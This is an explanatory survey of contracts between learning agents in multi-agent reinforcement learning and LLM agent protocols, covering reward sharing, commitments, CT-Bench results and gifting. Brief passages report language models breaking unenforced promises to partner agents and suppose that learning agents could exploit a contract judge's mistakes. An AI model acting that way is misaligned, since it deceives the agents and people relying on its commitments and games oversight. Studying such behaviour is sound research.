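# Contracts between learning agents: sharing reward, sharing information and dividing work

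## What a contract between learning agents is

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour to get more reward, a number it receives as it acts. When several learning agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, and agents that pursue only their own reward often all end up with less than they could have had. A contract between learning agents is an explicit agreement that sets what they pass to each other, under which conditions and for how long. They may pass reward, information or work, and the standing connection that carries it is called a link.

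The idea comes from economics. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation between AI agents, traces payments between the parties to Ronald Coase, who proposed them in 1960 for economies in which one party's activity harms others. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) applied formal contracts to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward by trial and error. The benefit of a contract there depends on what the agents do without one.

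### Several learners in one environment

An agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability based on what the agent observes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. One common method is gradient ascent, which estimates which small change to the policy would raise expected reward fastest and takes a step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

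The usual model of several agents in one changing environment is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everybody's actions, and a reward function $r^i$ for each agent $i$. At every step all agents act at once, each collects its own reward, and the state changes. Agent $i$ learns to maximise

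$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r^i(s_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^n_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, the $a_t$ are the agents' actions, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. In many of these games an agent observes only part of the state. Welfare is the sum of all agents' rewards, and nothing in the formula makes an agent care about it.

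An agent learning alone faces an environment with fixed rules. In a Markov game, each agent must also deal with the other agents' policies, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) stresses that these policies change while the agent learns. In game theory, such a process might settle at a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. All the agents can still do badly at such an equilibrium.

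### The example game

The smallest case is the prisoner's dilemma, a one-move game, shown here with the payoffs from Tewolde and colleagues. Each cell lists A's reward, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. So whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. Its welfare is 2, while mutual cooperation would yield 4.

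This is a social dilemma, in which each agent does best by acting selfishly, although all would be better off if all cooperated. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) uses a somewhat wider definition. Mutual cooperation must give an agent more reward than either mutual defection or being exploited, and the agent must have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed or fear. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator gives more reward than cooperating with it, and fear means that defecting against a defector gives more reward than cooperating with it. The example game has both, since 3 exceeds 2 and 1 exceeds 0.

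If A cooperates with probability $x$ and B with probability $y$, A's expected reward is $1 + 2y - x$. Raising $x$ lowers this reward by the same amount, whatever $y$ is, so every step of gradient ascent lowers $x$ until it reaches zero. B's learning lowers $y$ to zero in the same way, so selfish learners end with a reward of 1 each. Welfare is $2 + x + y$, so each of these steps reduces it, even though the agent taking the step increases its own reward.

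Experiments mostly match the algebra. Hughes and colleagues note that reinforcement learning reliably reaches the Nash equilibrium in social dilemmas, though no theorem guarantees it. Piche and colleagues trained several open language models by ordinary reinforcement learning, each on its own payoff, in three two-player dilemmas. Average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three, even though language models learn a good deal of human cooperativeness from their training text.

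When the game is repeated, an agent can reward or punish its partner for earlier choices. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses the example game with 1 subtracted from every payoff, which doesn't change the incentives. It notes that when the game repeats endlessly, cooperative equilibria exist, but agents that maximise their own reward rarely find them. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) study agents that have one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after it defected. The gap between the two measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. They work out that cooperating more raises an agent's own reward only if its partner's gap exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit, a ratio of one half in the example game.

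Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners at the same ratio. With equal learning rates, the whole population ended up always defecting. With learning rates spread between 0.01 and 0.39 around the same average, the population settled on a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and payoffs came close to the best possible. The slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for the others to learn to cooperate in return.

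Simpler learners can also escape mutual defection under some conditions. Q-learners keep a running estimate of what each action is worth and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that such agents move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy if they remember the last round and start with very optimistic estimates. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), the agents estimate only the value of cooperating and of defecting. Under some settings they leave mutual defection fairly often, but the disorder that follows lowers their estimates and they return to it. Mutual defection is thus the normal result of selfish learning, but it is not inevitable when the game repeats. In the single-move game, mutual defection is the benchmark for judging a contract. Each agent's reward of 1 is its outside option,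 which is what it gets without a contract, and the surplus from agreeing to cooperate is 2.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In the example game, an agent can cooperate by choosing a single action. In larger environments, agents must learn which long series of movements amounts to cooperating. Two of these environments recur throughout this field, both from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). In both, five agents move around a grid, each observing only the area around itself, and an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

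In the game Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water, which slowly fills with waste, is clean enough. The game starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow. An agent has to leave the field to clean the water, which earns it nothing, while the agents in the field get the benefit.

Harvest requires restraint rather than unpleasant work. Apples regrow faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. An agent that leaves the last apples in a patch gives up a guaranteed reward, and another agent may take them anyway.

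*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt both games to run quickly on modern hardware and measured how much selfish learning lowers returns. In Cleanup, agents that learned from their own reward had an average return of 0, against 970 for agents that all learned from the common total. In the open version of Harvest, the figures were 67 and 420. Agents defect out of greed in Cleanup, where apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough do, any other agent does better by picking. They defect out of fear in open Harvest, where a single defector can ruin the patches for everyone, so an agent no longer benefits from restraint once another agent abandons it. A contract for Cleanup therefore has to make cleaning worthwhile for an agent, while one for Harvest has to cover all, or nearly all, of the agents that can reach the apples.

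### What a link carries

Sharing reward, sharing information and dividing work each change a different part of the Markov game. Sharing reward changes the reward functions. In Cleanup, for example, the pickers might give a tenth of the reward from each apple to whoever is cleaning. This moves reward from one agent to another, so welfare changes only if the agents behave differently. Sharing information changes what an agent observes. An agent near the water could report the amount of waste to agents that cannot see it, and their best action might change even though their reward functions have not. Dividing work changes who does what. Two agents could agree that one cleans while the other picks, or that they swap roles every hundred steps.

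Real agreements mix reward sharing, information sharing and division of work. An agent will usually clean on another's behalf only in return for a share of the apples, and a report about the waste is worth rewarding only if it is true.

### How a contract binds

The contracts of Haupt and colleagues bind agents by changing their rewards. Agents voluntarily agree to transfers under stated conditions, and the environment then carries them out. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects against a cooperator transfers 1.5 of its reward to the cooperator. The two unequal outcomes of the example game, 3 and 0, become 1.5 and 1.5. A's expected reward is now $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}y$, exactly half of the welfare. Its slope in $x$ is now positive, so learning pushes $x$ up to one instead of down to zero.

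Neither agent has promised to cooperate, so both remain free to defect. An agent that defects transfers 1.5 of its reward and has then honoured the contract. The formalism in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, therefore does not include breach of contract. This arrangement depends on something outside the agents to observe the condition correctly and move the reward every time.

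Signing also turns a game of one move into a sequence in which one agent proposes a contract, the other accepts or refuses, and then both act. Nash equilibrium is too weak a test for sequences because it allows outcomes that depend on empty threats. For example, B might announce that it will refuse the contract above unless A adds a signing fee of 0.8. If A believes this, its best reply is to pay, since it gets 1.2 with the contract and 1 without it. Neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if A offered the contract without the fee, B would sign, because it would get 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring that no agent gain by deviating alone at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Haupt and colleagues use this stricter test in their theorem that a rich enough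 set of contracts leads to the highest possible welfare when all agents observe the full state.

A contract can instead restrict the agents' actions. In the 2020 work on alliances by Hughes and colleagues, each agent may at every step name a partner, an action for the partner and an action of its own. If two agents' offers match, the environment blocks every other action for both. This is an action commitment. In the example game, a matched offer to cooperate gives each agent 2, even if both policies would have defected. Breach is impossible here too, but only because the agents can no longer choose their actions freely, as they can under a contract that uses payments.

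Hughes and colleagues called the blocking of actions "heavy-handed and invasive" and also built a looser version, in which an agent has six steps to do what it promised and loses 1 if it fails. Unlike blocking, this version allows an agent to breach the contract. The fine affects incentives in the same way as a contract that changes reward, but nobody receives it, so it lowers welfare. In the example game, a fine of 1 would cancel the gain from defecting and leave an agent indifferent, so only a larger fine would reliably secure cooperation.

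The remaining possibility is that the contract is only words. In Trust-and-Split, a game that Piche and colleagues designed for language models, two players each send a message and then propose how to divide some coins. Each player privately knows how much the coins are worth to it, so the messages can help both, but they don't bind either player's proposal. In the example game, a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs in the table, and defecting still gives a player 1 more. Such an agreement can hold only if breaking it has bad enough consequences later, or if the agents have some disposition to keep their word. Experiments with language models have begun to test for that disposition.

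This all applies whatever a contract covers. For example, an agent that sells information might lose reward for a false report, have its observations copied to the buyer automatically, or simply say that it will be truthful.

### Reward in training and payoff in use

So far "reward" has covered two different things. During training, reward is a signal that the learning algorithm uses to change the policy. Any reward that still arrives after training is a payoff, which may matter a great deal to the agent's owner but no longer changes the agent's program. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes the role of reward in training by saying that it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner also argues that trained agents will not primarily value reward itself. That claim is more debatable, and this discussion of contracts relies only on the first one, that reward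 changes the agent during training.

An agent that learned to defect in the example game, and whose policy is now frozen, will keep defecting after it signs the contract with the payment of 1.5. Cooperating would now earn it more whatever its partner does, but that wasn't true when it learned its policy. Against a partner that cooperates, it gets 1.5 instead of 2. An agent that was still learning would switch to cooperating, given enough rounds. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) studies the frozen case for a single agent whose goal changes at deployment, with no new data or retraining available.

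A frozen policy can respond to a contract if the terms are among its inputs and its training included enough different terms for it to learn what they imply. *Hindsight Reward Tweaking via Conditional Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such policies, which take the parameters of the reward function as an extra input and change their behaviour when the parameters change. Training has to explore the range of parameters and the situations that arise under each of them. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* meets this requirement for contracts by training policies under randomly drawn ones, so that an agent has experienced payments of many sizes before it signs a contract.

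The available information can also differ between training and use. Piche and colleagues' method for teaching cooperation needs estimates of how well the other agent is doing, but the finished model acts only on its own observations. A contract that pays according to another agent's reward therefore needs a way to measure that reward in use, even if the training program had direct access to it.

Language models loosen the requirement without removing it. They can read a contract as text, whereas conventional reinforcement learners must be purpose-built for each mechanism, as Tewolde and colleagues observe. But reading a contract does not count as learning in the sense used here. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes supplying a fact in a prompt, which affects only the current session, from fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. If a model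 cooperates because its prompt contains a contract and an instruction to maximise its payoff, that shows it can work out what the terms imply. Prompting alone cannot show how the model would behave after thousands of rounds of training on that payoff.

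## How agents settle what a link means

Agents that want to use a link need a contract that specifies seven things: the parties, what passes between them, the condition that triggers it, the duration, the check on fulfilment, the remedy for breach and the way out. In the Cleanup agreement, for example, the pickers give a tenth of each apple to whoever is cleaning. The agents still have to settle whether an agent walking from the field to the water counts as a picker or a cleaner, whether "cleaning" means removing waste or merely standing by the water, how long the agreement lasts, who checks that an agent has cleaned, what happens if a picker keeps a whole apple, and whether anyone can leave early. Designers can settle all seven things in advance for agents that they build together, but agents that meet as strangers have to do it themselves.

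### One agreement in three forms

Suppose A and B want the contract for the example game in which a lone defector pays the cooperator. The shortest way to write it is as one number that fills a gap in a template: an agent that defects while the other cooperates transfers $\theta$ to it. With $x$ and $y$ again the probabilities that A and B cooperate, A's expected reward is

$$1 + (\theta - 1)\,x + (2 - \theta)\,y.$$

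Any $\theta$ above 1 makes cooperating worthwhile for A, whatever B does. The agents only have to agree on a number, say 1.5, which is easy to search for by trial and error. But whoever wrote the template chose everything else, so the agents could not use it to agree, for example, that a first defection goes unpunished.

A small structured record gives them more room:

```
{"parties": ["A", "B"],
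 "condition": "exactly one party defects",
 "giver": "the party that defected",
 "receiver": "the party that cooperated",
 "amount": 1.5,
 "rounds": [1, 100]}
```

The agents can now change the condition or the duration as well as the amount, and a program can carry out the resulting contract if it has a definition of "defects". The record still has no field for leaving before round 100 or for a giver with less than 1.5 to give.

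The third form is an English sentence: "Let's both cooperate for the next hundred rounds, and if one of us doesn't, it makes it up to the other." A sentence can cover cases for which nobody created a field, but this one doesn't specify the amount. A judge might take "makes it up" to mean repaying the 1 that cooperating costs. Then $\theta$ is 1, A's expected reward is $1 + y$, and A neither gains nor loses by cooperating. Another judge might restore the cooperator to the 2 it would have had if both had cooperated. Then $\theta$ is 2, A's expected reward is $1 + x$, and A earns 1 more by cooperating. So the judge's reading determines whether the agents have any reason to learn to cooperate.

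### Voting on what a message means

Agents that negotiate by message also need to know what a message such as "I promise" commits them to. In the 1990s, designers published standard languages for software agents to settle this, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, each with a fixed list of message types and definitions. Reed, Norman and Jennings (2002) argued in *Negotiating the Semantics of Agent Communication Languages* that no single list suits every situation and that agents should be able to choose the meanings at run time.

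They first showed how much the existing definitions differ. FIPA's "inform" and KQML's "tell" both require the sender to believe its own statement, but the equivalent message in KAoS, a third language, does not. FIPA's message succeeds when the hearer believes the statement, while KQML's only requires the hearer to believe that the sender believes it. The definition would matter to an agent paying for reports about the waste in Cleanup, because it determines whether the sender has to believe what it reports.

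Reed and colleagues treat each such difference as a dimension of a "semantic space", in which a message type is a point or a region. For contracts, the important dimensions describe an agent's freedom and draw on the work of the legal theorist Lars Lindahl. For any outcome, an agent may or may not have each of three permissions: to bring it about, to bring about the opposite, and to stay passive. It must have at least one, which leaves seven possible positions, from complete freedom to a strict duty. A promise to bring about an outcome moves the speaker to the position where it may do only that.

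The languages differ on who can make such a promise. FIPA and KQML have no single message for it, so Reed and colleagues reconstructed one from pairs of messages, such as a proposal and its acceptance. In the FIPA version, an agent can promise from any of the seven positions. The KQML version excludes only an agent that already has the duty. In the KAoS version, the agent must also have permission to bring about the outcome and believe it hasn't happened yet. An agent that had agreed never to leave the apple field could still promise to clean the water under the FIPA and KQML definitions, but not under the KAoS one.

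To choose among definitions, the agents vote. They must already know of one another and share terms for describing the dimensions. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. One agent announces the vote and the order in which the agents will hold a casting vote.
2. In each round, every agent broadcasts one message type that it wants in the language, or "null" if it is content.
3. The most popular suggestion joins the language. If there is a tie, the agent with the casting vote picks one of the tied suggestions.
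4. The vote ends with a round in which every agent broadcasts "null".

In the paper's worked example, three agents each suggest a different message type in the first round. Agent 1 proposes a command that obliges the hearer to act, but it gives its deciding vote to agent 3's version, which also forbids the speaker to interfere. After five rounds the language has five message types, and in the sixth round no agent supports adding another.

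A stubborn agent can get all its suggested meanings adopted by repeating them, but Reed and colleagues argue that it gains little because no agent has to use them. For example, a buyer might get a kind of "offer" adopted that binds the seller on acceptance but leaves the buyer free to look elsewhere. Sellers would then decline to deal on those terms. Reed and colleagues admit that this can end with no deal at all.

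A more serious weakness for contracts that share reward is that voting works poorly on continuous scales, as Reed and colleagues concede. Amounts of reward lie on such a scale. Agents that suggest 1.5 and 1.4 nearly agree, but the procedure counts these as different votes. The paper also has no experiment beyond the worked example, and its agents do not learn from reward.

### Debtor and creditor

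Lindahl's positions describe one agent at a time, and Reed and colleagues acknowledge that this loses the tie between the agent making a promise and the agent receiving it. Munindar Singh's work on commitments starts from that tie. In the form now common, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and an obligation that the debtor owes the creditor once the condition holds. Singh's 1999 paper, *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, also names a group within which the commitment applies, and sets out what the agents can do with the commitment. A debtor can create a commitment, discharge it by performing, cancel it, or delegate it to another agent. A creditor can release the debtor or assign the claim to someone else. Cancellation and release let a debtor leave a commitment without performing it, which the record for the example game did not provide for.

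Writing an agreement in this form can expose gaps in it. Suppose A commits to B that it will cooperate if B does, and B makes the same commitment to A. If only A defects, it has broken its commitment, because B cooperated. If both defect, neither condition holds, so neither agent has broken its commitment, even though this is the outcome they wanted to avoid. Unconditional commitments would close the gap, but they would oblige each agent to cooperate even with a defector. The notation also gives an agent no reason to keep its commitments, apart from whatever the group does to agents that break theirs.

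### Protocols that language models write

The voting procedure works only if agents share a formal vocabulary for meanings. Agents built on language models can explain what they mean in English instead, but running a model on every message is expensive. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduces Agora, a system in which agents talk in English until a kind of exchange becomes frequent enough to standardise.

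In their two-agent demonstration, an agent that manages guided tours in London keeps asking a weather agent for forecasts. After some exchanges in English, the two agree that a request will contain a date and a location, and a reply will contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. They write this down as a protocol document, a plain text with everything another agent would need to take part. A hash function turns the text into a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the text. Later requests carry the fingerprint and an address for downloading the document, so the receiver can check that it has the same version. Each agent's model also writes a routine, a small program that handles these messages without running the model again.

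Negotiating the format and writing the routines cost $0.043, while one exchange in English cost $0.020, so the agents saved money from the third use. Marro and colleagues also ran 1,000 queries through a network of 100 agents, which could reuse one another's documents. The total cost was $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only English.

Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, include a similar procedure in a wider design for connecting agents across the internet. In its "meta-protocol layer", an agent describes its needs in English and proposes some formats. The other agent accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal, and the two continue until they agree or give up. Both then generate code, agree on test data and test the code together before using it. If their needs change, they negotiate again.

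The joint test addresses a gap in Agora, where matching fingerprints prove that two agents hold the same text, but their models could still write programs from it that behave differently. The white paper reports no trials, so it is unknown whether the test catches such differences in practice.

Both designs settle the format and meaning of messages, and the Agent Network Protocol also establishes who the parties are by having agents sign their requests with verifiable identities. Neither gives agents an incentive to do what they agreed to. A weather agent that answered every request with "sunny", 20 degrees and no rain would still follow the negotiated format. Chang and colleagues also leave open how to reward agents for sharing the formats they have negotiated.

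Two surveys from 2026 looked for gaps across the whole field. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) rated 18 protocols and found that most deliver and structure messages well, but few help agents clarify an ambiguous request, keep a shared context or verify that a result matches what the sender meant. They give Agora full marks on all three, which seems generous because they credit its documents with a field for a task's purpose and success conditions, and the 2024 specification has no such field. They also give the Agent Network Protocol no credit for clarification, although its agents exchange proposals and counter-proposals in English.

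*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine protocols selected in July 2025. Of these, only Agora and the Agent Network Protocol let agents negotiate formats at run time, and Sander and colleagues judge that this severely reduces efficiency. This doesn't contradict the savings Marro and colleagues reported for Agora, because they compared it with conversation in English, not with formats fixed in advance.

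Sander and colleagues found that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement were widely missing. But the white paper for the Agent Network Protocol specifies encrypted messages and human approval for transfers of funds. This approval does not prove that the other agent delivered what the payment was for.

### CT-Bench

In most work on contracts in reinforcement learning, agents bargain over a single number in a fixed contract. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate fuller terms, and compared contracts written as records with contracts left in English.

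Their test, CT-Bench, is a game for two players on a board of four by four tiles. Both players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Each step costs a chip of the tile's colour. One player, Red, starts with 14 red chips and the other, Blue, with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the start and goal tiles. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that does not scores nothing. The 80 boards are of three kinds:

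- On 20 independent boards, each player can finish alone.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone and Blue cannot.

In the main version, players cannot swap chips directly. They promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and nothing enforces the promise. Keeping it costs 5 points per chip, and a player that no longer needs its partner has no selfish reason to pay. Wyse and colleagues then added three kinds of contract, which the players could negotiate for up to eight turns before the game began:

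- A tile record lists the tiles that each player will pay for on the other's behalf. The game makes these payments automatically, and a player that cannot pay scores zero.
- A natural-language contract covers the same kind of promise but consists of the negotiation itself, in English.
- A points record sets how many points, from 0 to 20, a player gives the other if it reaches the goal.

A separate model, Qwen-3-235B, acted as judge. For the two kinds of record, it only wrote up what the players had agreed, and both players had to accept the result. For natural-language contracts, it reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the contract covered the proposed move. It approved 1,155 moves and was wrong about three, each time confusing a tile with one nearby. That count excludes any moves it wrongly refused.

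Each of six models played against a copy of itself, under a prompt telling it to care only about its own score. The table shows how often the models broke unenforced promises when they had no contract, and their joint reward as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Joint reward, no contract | Tile record | Natural language | Points record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
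| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| **Mean** | **32%** | **0.77** | **0.89** | **0.75** | **0.78** |

Tile records raised the average from 0.77 to 0.89. The whole gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, while the other three barely changed. Haiku-4.5 already kept almost all its promises, so enforcement could improve little. LLaMA Scout broke half of its promises and still did not benefit, so unreliability alone does not determine which models gain.

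Two further comparisons suggest that tile records help mainly by replacing promises that a partner might break. In another version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot and so had no promises to break, tile records raised joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the mutually dependent boards. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged at most 3 points against Qwen-3-30B, which took its help and gave almost none back. With a tile record, GPT-4.1 averaged about 50. The record slightly lowered scores between reliable partners. Two copies of Haiku-4.5 averaged 70 points each without a contract, the highest average a pair can reach, and 65 with a tile record.

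Natural-language contracts did worst on the mutually dependent boards, where the players most needed each other. Both players finished in 46% of those games with a natural-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a tile record. The natural-language contracts themselves were not obviously worse, since both forms covered about 1.3 tiles per player. Each player needed two, so the players still had to make further deals during the game. They proposed 1.4 of these per game with natural-language contracts and 3.0 with tile records. Models that turned down a deal gave the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% with tile records.

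Wyse and colleagues conclude that models given a contract in English rely on it too heavily and stop trading. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from what the models wrote about their own reasoning. Part of the explanation may simply be that a missing tile is easier to spot in a short list of tiles than in a long negotiation full of rejected offers.

On the asymmetric boards, Blue, the weaker player, got most of the benefit. Tile records raised Blue's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. On only 6% of these boards did both players score more than they could have alone, up from none without a contract. Red could finish by itself, so a Red player that reasoned well would have demanded more or refused to sign. But about half of the tile records on these boards gave each player the same number of tiles.

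Red bargained harder over points. In 39% of the points records on asymmetric boards, only one player was to receive anything, and in one sample negotiation Blue agreed to give up 18 of its points in return only for Red's help. Red secured a net 12.9 points on average when two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position, compared with 5.1 when they could not.

These results come from one run per board, except for GPT-4.1, which had five. The extra runs did not change the ranking of contracts for that model, but they changed its rate of joint finishes with natural-language contracts by ten percentage points. All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones may handle a contract in English better. The models did not learn from their scores. Each pair played a board once, so breaking a promise could not damage a player's reputation.

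### Cases that nobody foresaw

Tile records did well on boards that never changed. Wyse and colleagues caution that such precise contracts may do worse where agents cannot foresee every outcome. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover every case that might arise, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in their 2019 paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare the reward function that a designer gives an AI system to a contract between the two, and expect it to be incomplete for the same reasons. People cannot think of every case, drafting terms takes effort, and a court cannot verify everything that matters. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way even if the contract doesn't mention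 it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

The same problem affects contracts between learning agents. Suppose A and B have signed the record with a payment of 1.5, and the reward for exploiting a cooperator then rises from 3 to 4. The program still makes every payment correctly, and neither agent has breached the contract. But an agent that defects against a cooperator now keeps 2.5 after the payment, while cooperating earns it 2, so learning moves the agents away from the mutual cooperation they wanted the contract to secure.

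A judge who understood the purpose of the English version could raise the payment. But this discretion creates a different risk when the agents learn, because an agent whose reward rose with each of the judge's mistakes in its favour would learn to produce more of them. Three wrong approvals in 1,155 is a low rate, but it comes from models that were not looking for the judge's mistakes.

Agents can also leave terms open on purpose and renegotiate when something changes, as the Agent Network Protocol allows. Renegotiation favours the agent that has already benefited. If A cleans the water for a hundred steps because B has promised to clean for the next hundred, B can demand new terms at step 101, when A cannot take its work back. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and an agent that expects it may refuse to clean first.

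## Gifts and fixed shares of reward

In what researchers call gifting, an agent can give some of its reward to another agent at any step without negotiating terms. Gifting needs no definition of "cleaning" and no judge, because nobody has promised anything. But a selfish agent has no reason to keep giving. Reward shares remove that choice because the agents agree in advance that a fraction of each agent's reward belongs to someone else, whatever any of them does.

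### Why selfish agents stop giving

Suppose agent $i$ can give away an amount $g_i$, which the other $N-1$ agents split equally. If $r_i$ is its reward from the game itself, it ends up with

$$r_i - g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j.$$

The last term does not depend on agent $i$, so the agent always gets $g_i$ more by giving nothing. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) use this in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* to prove that gifts do not change the equilibria of a one-move game. No agent gives anything at a Nash equilibrium, and without gifts the game is the original one. Mutual defection therefore remains the only equilibrium in the example game. The proof does not cover repeated games, where an agent might cooperate only while gifts keep arriving.

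In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) ran the first experiment on gifts between learning agents, with ten agents in a version of Harvest. Each agent had one beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps, and another that split a gift of 1 unit of reward among the agents within range. Early in training, when the agents acted mostly at random, some gave away more than they gathered, but by the end the agents hardly gave at all.

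The gifts still changed how the agents learned. Agents without gifts went through a collapse from about episode 1,500 to 3,500, in which they stripped the apple patches. They recovered by learning to knock one another out of the game until few enough remained for the apples to last. Agents with gifts avoided the collapse and reached their best returns nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

Generosity explains little of this. An agent that gave by accident while exploring lost reward only if another agent was in range, so it had an early reason to remove any agent in front of it. According to Lupu and Precup, it had therefore already learned to aim by the time apples became scarce. They also tried gifts from a separate budget, which took nothing from the giver's reward, and those agents suffered the full collapse. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams in the trained agents, every group eventually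 stripped the patches, though agents trained with gifts that reduced the giver's reward took longer to become greedy.

Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, simulated markets with 10, 50 and 100 selfish producers, in which one agent's output lowers the others' returns. Some of the agents could share reward, in amounts that they chose along with their output, so these "shares" were really gifts and followed the formula above. Over ten runs, total reward rose with the number of sharers, but agents that did not share earned more than those that did. Each sharer would have earned more by giving nothing, but the sharers kept giving because the search procedure kept some random variation in the amounts and ruled out negative ones.

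### What gifts can still do

Some games have a good equilibrium that learners usually miss. In the Stag Hunt, two agents each choose to hunt or to forage. Foraging always earns 1, and hunting together earns 2 each, but in the middle version an agent that hunts alone loses 6. The game has two equilibria, one where both agents hunt and one where both forage. Hunting earns more than foraging on average only if the partner hunts with probability above 7/8, so most learners end up foraging.

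Wang and colleagues let the agents give gifts of 10 and trained them 1,024 times from random starting points. Both agents learned to hunt in 21.4% of runs, compared with 8.6% without gifts. When an agent lost 10 for hunting alone, gifts raised this share from 0% to 19.0%. When it lost only 2, gifts lowered the share slightly, from 25.4% to 22.0%. The benefit was smaller in a four-agent version, where gifts raised the share from 5.1% to 7.4%.

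Their explanation is that gifts work as insurance, reducing the loss from hunting alone. But in a one-move game the partner's gift arrives whether the receiver hunts or forages, so it cannot favour hunting. It has no effect on the receiver's learning in their mathematical analysis, which uses exact gradients. The giver's own loss is a likelier cause. An agent that loses 10 whenever it gives will shift quickly towards its two actions without a gift, and fastest towards the one it already takes more often. Two agents that both hunt more often than they forage can therefore pass the 7/8 mark before the risk of hunting alone pushes them back towards foraging.

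Either way, the better equilibrium must already exist. The example game has none, so making its agents cooperate requires a transfer that they cannot stop at will.

### Fixed shares in the example game

With reward shares, each agent's utility, meaning the reward it ends up with and learns from, is a weighted sum of everybody's rewards:

$$u_i = \sum_j w_{ji}\, r_j,$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the fraction of agent $j$'s reward that goes to agent $i$, and the fractions of each agent's reward add up to 1. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses the same formula but lets each agent change its fractions at every step. A contract for reward shares fixes them.

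Suppose A and B each pass a fraction $s$ of their reward to the other. With $x$ and $y$ again the probabilities that A and B cooperate, A's expected utility is

$$u_A = (1-s)(1 + 2y - x) + s(1 + 2x - y) = 1 + (3s-1)\,x + (2-3s)\,y.$$

Cooperating lowers A's own reward by 1, but A now loses only $1-s$ of that. It also raises B's reward by 2, of which A receives $2s$. If $s$ is greater than one third, A does better by cooperating whatever B does, so cooperation is a dominant strategy. The same holds for B. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each earns 2.

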